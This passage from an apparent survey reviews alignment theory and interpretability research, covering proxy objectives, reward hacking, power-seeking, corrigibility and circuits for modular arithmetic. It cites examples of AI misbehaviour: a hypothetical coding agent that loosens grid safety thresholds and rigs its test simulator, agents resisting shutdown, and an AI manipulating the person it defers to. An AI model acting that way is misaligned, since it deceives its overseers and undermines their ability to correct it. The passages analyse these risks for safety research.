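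A proxy can be almost entirely correct and still lead to disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a collision. An AI that agrees about the first three settings but values the collision at 1 will choose the collision if it optimises hard enough. More generally, if people consider no outcome perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass any test that tolerates an error about even one outcome. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a test that tolerates errors about 0.1% of them is already too lenient.

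The theorem shows that catastrophic values could pass the test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them. It also assumes unlimited optimisation. An AI that chose at random from its favourite 10% of the 1,024 settings would have only a 1% chance of picking the one it was wrong about. Cross and colleagues recommend such designs, which researchers call quantilizers.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) combines several of these ideas in the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Developers compress a complicated goal into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Optimisation then pushes the model towards the behaviour that the score gets wrong, and the model and its evaluator adapt to each other. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the same framework but points out that compression alone need not cause hacking,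 since a single number can rank outputs perfectly for some tasks. The hypothesis classifies known failures well, but it gives no way to calculate how much compression or optimisation is too much, so it falls short of the stringency that Kitcher demanded. It also does not explain why a model that learns to cheat on tests sometimes misbehaves in unrelated ways.

### Alignment as generalisation

If every proxy is flawed, developers might do better to use many of them. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. The car could imitate them better on average, by predicting routine driving more accurately, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. If developers set separate requirements for hazards, stop signs and wide roads, success on one could not make up for failure on another.

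In their framework, each requirement has a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations in which it applies, and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T that represents what the developers want. The aim is to find a model h that minimises the probability of violating a requirement drawn from T:

P₍ℓ,D,τ₎∼T ( E_x∼D [ℓ(h, x)] > τ ).

Learning theorists have long asked when success on training examples extends to new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose treating alignment the same way, by asking when a system that meets requirements on training examples will also meet them on new ones. They call the framework Aligned-PAC learning, after a standard theory in which a learner should be "probably approximately correct".

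Their most useful result is about testing a finished model. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and a tester draws 600 new requirements from T and checks the model on 35 new examples of each. If the model violates more than 1% of all requirements by more than 0.1, it has less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This is true of any model, whatever its size or training, so the result helps with decisions about release. It also covers some rare dangers, because a requirement about hazards can have its own set of hazardous situations, however seldom they occur on the road.

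A second result concerns an algorithm that trains many models in turn, each time giving more weight to the requirements the previous model met worst. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it runs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that this system will meet all the training requirements if some single model can meet every requirement with room to spare, and if each round of training finds a model close to the best possible for the current weights. The second assumption is demanding because nobody can guarantee that gradient descent will find such a model. With 100 requirements and a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds of training at 95% confidence, though checking more examples per round would reduce this to the low thousands.

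Neither result shows when a model that meets its training requirements will also meet unseen ones, which is the step that gives the paper its name. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that question open. All their guarantees are also relative to T, so they do not protect against a danger that nobody thought to include. Choosing T involves much of the original difficulty of saying what people want, although developers may find it easier to write many specific requirements than one complete objective.

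### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that designers could not practically provide enough information to make some objectives safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages a power grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

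They define catastrophe using two baselines. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the whole world. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold V† that lies between the expected values of these two cases. If a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold, their theorem requires its objective to contain at least

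(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2)

bits of information about what the designers want. V̄ is the average true reward from pursuing the best objective chosen without any knowledge of people's preferences, and σ is the standard deviation of that reward. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the stated chances of heads. It roughly reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, is at most p. Designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to identify about 1/p safe ones.

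If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small compared with the data developers already use. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger amounts by suggesting that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. The conclusion that a safe objective is impractical therefore depends on numbers that the theorem does not provide.

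The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which outcomes form groups of equal value, and argue that this would hardly reduce the information required. Their argument assumes that a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. But a capable agent should find it much easier to keep the lights on somehow than to bring about one exact sequence of events. The bound weakens as such broad groups become easier to reach.

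According to a theorem called "Goldilocks' Law", under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information about people's preferences can be useful if designers suitably limit how hard the agent optimises it. This agrees with the analysis of heavy-tailed errors, but developers cannot use either result to calculate the right limit for a real system.

### Coherence and power-seeking

Other theorists try to derive an AI's behaviour from the fact that it is a capable agent. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions acts as if maximising the average of some quantity, called utility. Alignment researchers have often argued that advanced AI will satisfy these conditions because violating them would leave it worse off. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for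 each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. If this argument were correct, one mathematical description would fit every sufficiently capable AI.

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the theorems usually cited describe agents that satisfy certain conditions, but do not prove that other agents must lose out. One condition is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers an undamaged piano to a scratched one, but has no preference between either piano and a holiday. It could swap the undamaged piano for the holiday and then the holiday for the scratched piano, ending up with something worse than it started with. Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this loss and keep its incomplete preferences if it never accepts anything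 worse than an option it has already turned down. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent would often gain by committing in advance to choices that fill the gaps in its preferences, so incomplete preferences might not last.

Researchers also have trouble deriving predictions from the coherence argument. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches for ever maximises a function that assigns one to a history of endless twitching and zero to every other history. To predict anything from coherence, researchers have to assume something about which utility functions AI systems will have.

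Alexander Turner and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by counting reward functions. In a simple example, an agent that accepts being switched off ends in one state, while an agent that stays on can reach any of three others. If the rewards of the four states are independent draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. If the agent can reach 999 states by staying on, the share rises to 99.9%. Turner and colleagues proved more general results for environments with suitable symmetries, and interpreted them as showing a tendency to seek power.

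This counting argument does reduce many cases to one principle, because it explains why agents with very different goals might all resist being switched off. But developers do not choose rewards at random, and a network trained on a reward is not necessarily an optimal agent for it. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the argument to some agents that are not optimal, though the extended version still requires assumptions about how training selects among possible goals. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established the further claim that power-seeking makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic.

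Thornley's objection also applies to the counting argument, which assumes a reward function that ranks every pair of outcomes. He has proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. If the proposal works, the tendency Turner described depends on a design choice and does not hold for all capable agents.

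### Capable agents must contain world models

Jonathan Richens and colleagues started from the less controversial premise that an agent succeeds at what people ask of it. In 2025 they proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, meaning information that predicts how its environment responds to its actions. An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need one.

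The proof also shows how to extract the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. She lets the agent choose between two goals for its next 1,000 presses, either opening the door at most k times or opening it more than k times, and observes which goal it pursues. She repeats this for different values of k. If the agent's choice changes when k is around 300, the door must open on about 30% of presses. More presses make the estimate more precise.

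Like Carnot's limit, this result does not depend on design, and it rules out a highly general agent that knows nothing about how its actions affect the world. However, it assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely. Researchers also recover the world model from the agent's choices, so the theorem does not help them find it in the weights. Knowing the world model is also not enough to predict what an agent will do when left to itself, because two agents with identical world models can have opposite aims.

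### Natural latents

If every capable agent must model the world, it would help to know whether AI systems divide it into the same concepts as people do. Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents describes conditions under which they should. A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Given two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately:

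- mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ);
- redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. The bias satisfies mediation because someone who knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time learns nothing about X₂ from X₁. It also satisfies redundancy because either half is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.02. The bias together with the result of the 17th flip satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because X₂ does not reveal the 17th flip. Whether the coin favours heads usually satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because someone who knows only that it favours heads can still learn from X₁ whether to expect 55% or 90% heads in X₂.

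Wentworth and Lorell proved that any latent satisfying mediation determines every latent satisfying redundancy. This is because a latent that satisfies mediation must contain everything the two halves have in common, while one that satisfies redundancy contains only what both halves reveal. So if two agents make the same predictions and each uses a natural latent, each agent's latent determines the other's, even if one agent thinks in percentages and the other in odds. If concepts such as "person" were natural latents, developers could hope to find them in an AI and refer to them when specifying what it should do.

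Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed an earlier version of this theory in March 2023. They found that its central claim, that different minds will converge on the same abstractions, was still unproven. The existing theorems covered idealised cases, and there was little experimental evidence. Later that year, Wentworth and Lorell published the natural-latent conditions and bounds for cases where the conditions hold only approximately. This work answers part of the criticism, but the theorem still assumes that the agents make the same predictions, and it does not establish that trained networks use natural latents. Measured similarities between models are relevant to whether they do, but would not show that concepts such as harm or consent are natural latents.

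### Do human values have a short description?

The strongest reason to doubt that alignment reduces to a few principles is that human values, which AI is meant to be aligned with, may have no short description. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values have many parts and that leaving out just one can ruin the result. For example, a future optimised for everything except novelty might consist of the same excellent experience repeated for ever. *A Mike's-Eye View*, a researcher's personal account of work at the Alignment Research Center, likewise notes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, although people have been trying to find one for a very long time. Their failure is evidence, but not proof, that no short description exists.

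*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment has no fixed target, because people's values differ, conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Even with a fixed target, Großmann thinks, nobody could guarantee that a complex system would meet it under all conditions. One failure per million uses still means a thousand failures in a billion uses. And even if each system were aligned, groups of them might not be. He cites a study in which teams of agents, built from models trained to follow the same written principles, met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

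Großmann bases the second claim partly on impossibility results from computer science. Checking even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, no method can decide in every case whether an action will cause harm. But as with unreadable programs, these results apply to methods that must work on every possible system. A developer needs to verify only one system and could design it to be easier to check. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions, and that the results rule out only a general procedure.

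Großmann himself tries to explain many failures with a few general claims. Like the second law of thermodynamics, these claims state what nobody can do. Engineers can use the second law to calculate how close an engine is to the limit, but Großmann's claims come without such a calculation. They support his practical advice to keep monitoring AI systems and make institutions more resilient, but they don't indicate how much safety that would achieve.

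A common reply to the complexity of value is that designers need not describe human values if they can build an AI that lets people correct it, a property called corrigibility. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described one way it could arise. Suppose an AI thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the AI asks first, and the user knows which case holds and vetoes the action when it is bad, the average is 8. The AI therefore does better by deferring, even though nobody has given it a list of values. This incentive disappears if the AI becomes certain of what the user wants, even if it is wrong, and it can also fail if the user often makes mistakes.

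Max Harms argued in 2024 that corrigibility is simpler than human values and that developers should make it an AI's only goal. Marklund and colleagues offer some support, since their theorem covers only objectives that designers fix in advance. They expect that an agent that keeps learning what people want would need less information at the start, but they leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes deferring to the user's future self as part of the best current plans but doesn't argue that it is simpler.

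All these proposals face the difficulty that an AI can influence the person it defers to. If it is rewarded for what users later approve of, it can earn that reward by improving their situation or by manipulating their judgement. The same Alignment Research Center researcher considers separating the two a real technical problem. A rule for doing so would have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, advice and teaching, which also change what people want. If that distinction needs as many exceptions as human values do, deferring to correction will not be much simpler to specify than those values.

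## Experiments on small networks that can be fully reverse-engineered

General claims about human values are hard to test because nobody can specify the right answers. Some interpretability researchers have instead trained small networks on tasks where they know the right answer for every possible input. The task they use most is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the clock starts again after 12. In general, a + b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. Researchers first proposed several conflicting explanations of how networks do this and later unified most of them.

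### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of the training pairs right, but only by memorising them, and it failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

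The network had learned to place numbers on circles. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/n, where the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 wind round the circle. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This yields the angle for a + b. Each possible answer c then gets the score

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

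which is highest for the right answer, because every cosine in the sum is then 1.

For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. If the network uses only k = 1, the answer 2 scores 1 and the closest wrong answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.623. Adding k = 2 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the best wrong score to 0.401. Modulo 113, a single frequency would hardly separate the right answer from its neighbours, which would score 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

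The formula with these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved the network's performance.

Nanda and colleagues also explained the sudden jump by tracking how well the network did when it could use only the five frequencies. This restricted performance improved steadily long before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. The jump came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. This matters for safety because abilities that appear suddenly are hard to prepare for. But the researchers had to understand the finished mechanism before they could measure its growth, so their method can't be used to detect in advance an ability that nobody has studied yet.

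### Several explanations of the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in a network's design seemed to produce a different algorithm. The trigonometric method, which they called the "clock", requires multiplication, which a transformer's attention can do. In a network with attention fixed at a constant value, they found a method they called the "pizza". It averages two points on a circle and works out which slice of the circle the resulting point is in.

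The pizza method multiplies each frequency's contribution to the score by |cos(πk(a − b)/n)|, so it works badly when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In the example above, 3 and 6 are almost opposite on a circle of seven. With k = 1, the right answer scores only 0.22 and its nearest rivals 0.14. With k = 2, the same two numbers are next to each other, and with both frequencies combined the right answer scores 1.12 and the best wrong answer 0.36. Zhong and colleagues' network needed several circles for this reason. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

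"The Clock and the Pizza" examined networks trained on modular addition. When single circles in one network's embeddings were isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula only 75%. Other networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel or used methods without circles. Finding so many solutions to such a simple task seemed to leave little hope of a general account of larger models.

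Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tried to generalise the clock in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five cards. Each operation a can be represented by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues argued that networks learn such matrices, multiply them, and score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), so the clock is a special case. The matrices a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied between training runs.

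*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network on the same card problem and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in one trivial case. The paper proposed a simpler mechanism. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position i, and the second moves the card in position j to position 5. If i = j, the two shuffles together move the card in position 1 to position 5. A typical neuron receives a number that depends on i and an opposite number that depends on j, so the total is zero only if i = j. A nonzero total rules out that move, and enough such neurons rule out every order but one. Mathematicians call sets such as "all shuffles that move the first card to position 5" cosets.

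The networks' neurons output zero when their total input is negative, which throws away information. Based on this account, Stander and colleagues made the odd prediction that the networks would work better if each neuron output the absolute value of its total instead. When they made this change, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* later found that both sides had described real properties of the neurons. The networks do use the matrices, but each matrix only rearranges a small set of vectors. For five cards, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The new account implies that the common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare kind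 at least 100.

The compact proofs based on this combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. The coset explanation alone gave no useful guarantee for any of them. Stander and colleagues' interventions also gave similar results on a network that could not have worked the way they describe. An explanation can therefore pass several experimental tests and still be incomplete.

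### One abstract algorithm for addition

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) claims that all the circular solutions to modular addition use the same algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by finding these two easier remainders for the sum and choosing the only answer that fits both.

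Primes such as 59 and 113 don't split up like this, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar. A neuron that follows a wave of frequency k is active only for answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. The clock and the pizza are two ways of finding these groups.

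The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses m random frequencies, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm with probability at least q, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Six frequencies are enough for the right answer to lead by a tenth of the maximum score with 90% probability when n = 113, and 13 are enough when n = 1,000,000. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues also tested networks with one to four layers under many training settings. They could usually replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy, although later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

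This is fairly strong consolidation, because one statement covers findings that had seemed incompatible and yields a numerical prediction. It has gaps, however. The simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the inputs, use every available frequency instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues know which design changes remove this behaviour but not why. Their extension to all groups is a conjecture that relies on the coset account of card shuffling.

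In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each type, and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks, these inputs formed a filled disc, as the pizza account predicts, and hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. They concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the clock formula predicts those networks' scores well but describes an intermediate step that does not happen. A network that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead, and the disc is that surface flattened.

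### Why training finds these solutions

Theorists have since begun to derive the circuits from the equations of training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that several frequencies compete inside each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate, so the random starting weights determine which one it is. Each neuron then produces a noisy signal for the right answer, and the noise cancels when the signals from many neurons are combined.

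In June the same team extended part of this to every finite group. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, one of the basic sets of matrices from which the others are built. They present this as an example of learning mechanics, and it is a good one because it replaces an observation about particular networks with a theorem. But the theorem covers only two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. It also assumes training on every possible pair, so it cannot explain how a network learns to handle pairs it has not seen. For groups in which order matters, such as card shuffles, it does not fully describe how the neurons combine to give the answer.

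Periodic features also appear in quite different systems, including an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, 2026). However, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that the circles networks use for modular addition contradict a more general principle, the theory of neural collapse. According to that theory, a trained classifier spreads its categories as evenly as possible, which takes n − 1 dimensions for n possible answers. The circles have only two dimensions, so the structure of the task overrides the general rule.

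### How language models do arithmetic

A language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and it appears to use messier methods than a small network trained only on arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of its performance on simple problems. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers.

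Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. For instance, when the problem is 226 − 68, one neuron makes any answer between 150 and 180 more likely. Others respond to patterns in one of the two numbers. Many of these weak effects add up to the answer, 158, which no single rule gives. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules and described the result as a "bag of heuristics". They counted a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped enough with those the rule predicted, so the 91% depends partly on which rules they listed and how much overlap they required.

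In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found more organisation in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path computed an approximate answer of around 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ended in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

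*Close enough?* (2026) reviews several descriptions from later studies before turning to multiplication errors. In one, models represent numbers as waves, with slow waves for the approximate size of the answer and fast ones for remainders. In another, they place numbers on a helix and combine the helices of a and b to get a helix for a + b. A third has separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. These may partly be the same finding in different terms. For example, a slow wave and a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 both carry information about size, and a wave that repeats every ten numbers carries the units digit. The card-shuffling dispute ended similarly, but there the researchers could show exactly how the two accounts were related.

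*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) offers the most direct comparison with the small networks. It studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, handles hours, days and months. These are modular addition problems, so the model could have used the one-step method. Instead, it does ordinary addition in base 10 and then converts the result. Asked for the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then turn 14 into February. The model has the same kind of periodic features as the small networks but uses a different algorithm. The study makes no claim about other language models.

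### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train language models that are easier to reverse-engineer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model did not need for a given simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model had no complete substitute elsewhere.

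For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than leading language models have. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. This could make sparse models useful for studying deployed systems, provided that the translation preserves the behaviour in question.

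*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This makes it easier to list what the weights do, but it does not shorten the list. One weight can also belong to several circuits and do something different in each.

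### The advantage of known mathematics

Researchers may have been able to unify the findings on modular addition only because mathematicians had already done the hard part. Waves, cosets and group representations were in textbooks before anyone trained these networks. Stander and colleagues acknowledge that even with the added advantages of a small model and access to every possible input, the project was "quite challenging". A researcher studying deception in a large language model has none of these advantages.

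The known mathematics also helped researchers find their mistakes. They could check an explanation against every input and prove how two explanations were related. Without these checks, they might have accepted the coset account as complete. In a subject that is less well understood, researchers could agree on a principle simply because nobody had a good way to refute it.

On the other hand, the networks learned this mathematics without being given it, because it was an efficient way to do the task. Other tasks may have efficient solutions that people have not yet described. But the mathematics of arithmetic is equally well known, and researchers still have only several partial accounts of how language models do it, so unfamiliar mathematics cannot be the only obstacle to reverse-engineering. The small networks learned a single task, and most were trained with a penalty that removed whatever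 the task did not need. A language model, by contrast, can keep many overlapping shortcuts as long as they usually give the right answer.

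## Experiments comparing the internal structures of different models

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits. If this universality hypothesis is correct, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and look up the parts of any new model in it. They would have to start again with each new release if every language model had its own mixture of shortcuts.

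Two networks can be "the same" in that they give the same answers, follow the same steps, hold the same information along the way, or have individual neurons that match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate kinds of universality. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, uses a simpler division between weak universality, in which models share algorithms, and strong universality, in which their internal representations approach one common form. The survey finds more support for the weak version.

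### Neurons

Gurnee and colleagues tested universality at the level of individual neurons. They took five GPT-2 language models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, and ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through them. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it best. With so many candidates, some will correlate by chance, so they subtracted a baseline, the best correlation they found using random mixtures of neurons. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) beat this baseline by more than 0.5. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in a Pythia model.

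Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, but most of the neurons that passed it had clear meanings. One responds to medical text, and another makes the years from 1700 to 2050 less likely as the next word. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% of such neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly increased the loss. Models that share a design and training data should be the easiest to match, so models from different companies probably have even fewer neurons in common.

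Two models can learn the same things without having matching neurons. Suppose one network has one neuron for temperature and one for humidity, while a second network has one neuron for their sum and one for their difference. No neuron has an exact counterpart, but both networks hold the same information. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports this kind of relation in small transformers, up to the size of Pythia-70m. The directions that represent features in two training runs matched only after one model's activation space was rotated. The paper predicts that, with this rotation applied, tools that work on activations will transfer between models better than tools tied to particular weights.

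### Features

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests whether two models arrange their features in the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to list candidate features in each model and paired features that were active on the same tokens. They measured how well linear transformations could line up the two arrangements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired features at random. In two small Pythia models, 24 features related to emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs.

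These scores describe only the best-matched part of each model. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195 for the same Gemma layers. The unmatched features may also reflect differences between the autoencoders more than differences between the models, because two autoencoders trained on the same model find partly different features.

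Lan and colleagues hope that similarities between models' internal structures will let researchers transfer safety methods from one model to another. They cite work that found, in each of 13 models, a direction in activation space that makes the model refuse harmful instructions. Although all 13 models have such a direction, researchers still have to locate it in each one.

### Attention heads and circuits

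Circuits seem to persist even when their parts change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights while the models trained on 300 billion tokens. One task was to complete sentences like Sun and Toneva's about John and Mary, where the answer is "Mary". Some attention heads copy a name into the answer, and others keep them from copying "John", which has already appeared twice. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept answering correctly.

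To test whether the algorithm had survived, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step and divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling every component that could have contributed to that step. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. It stayed stable throughout training and was also high in the larger models. Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text.

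All these models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Models from different families can work differently. Both GPT-2 and Pythia have heads that make repeated names less likely, but in GPT-2 these heads suppress Mary, the correct answer, while in Pythia they suppress John and improve the answer. This fits the low similarity that Sun and Toneva measured between the two families on the same task.

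In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied a simpler component, the "1-back" head, which attends to the preceding token. The circuit that completes "Inspector" with "Marlow" depends on such a head. Trott examined nine training runs for each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million weights. In all of them, 1-back heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A curve that used only the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the preceding token. The heads appeared slightly earlier in larger models. Their location was much less predictable. Even in the smallest model, they were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

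A component chosen because it is simple and useful may be unusually stable, so Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every head. They trained small transformers in 26 configurations, most of them 50 times each, and looked for the closest match to each head in the same layer of the retrained copies. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best match was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's output than the stable heads in the same layer. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, was much more stable than the heads.

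Some of the variation comes from the methods used to find circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes repeated searches for circuits in five Pythia models under five kinds of input. About 90% of the connections found for only one kind of input appeared in just one of three searches, while most of those found for all five kinds appeared in all three. The connections common to all five kinds, used alone, gave the correct answer 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit did.

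*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that one model may use several mechanisms for what researchers call a single task. A circuit found with one version of a task, such as sentences in the active voice, often failed on another version. Two groups that used different sentences might therefore mistake a difference between their tests for a difference between their models.

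### The Platonic representation hypothesis

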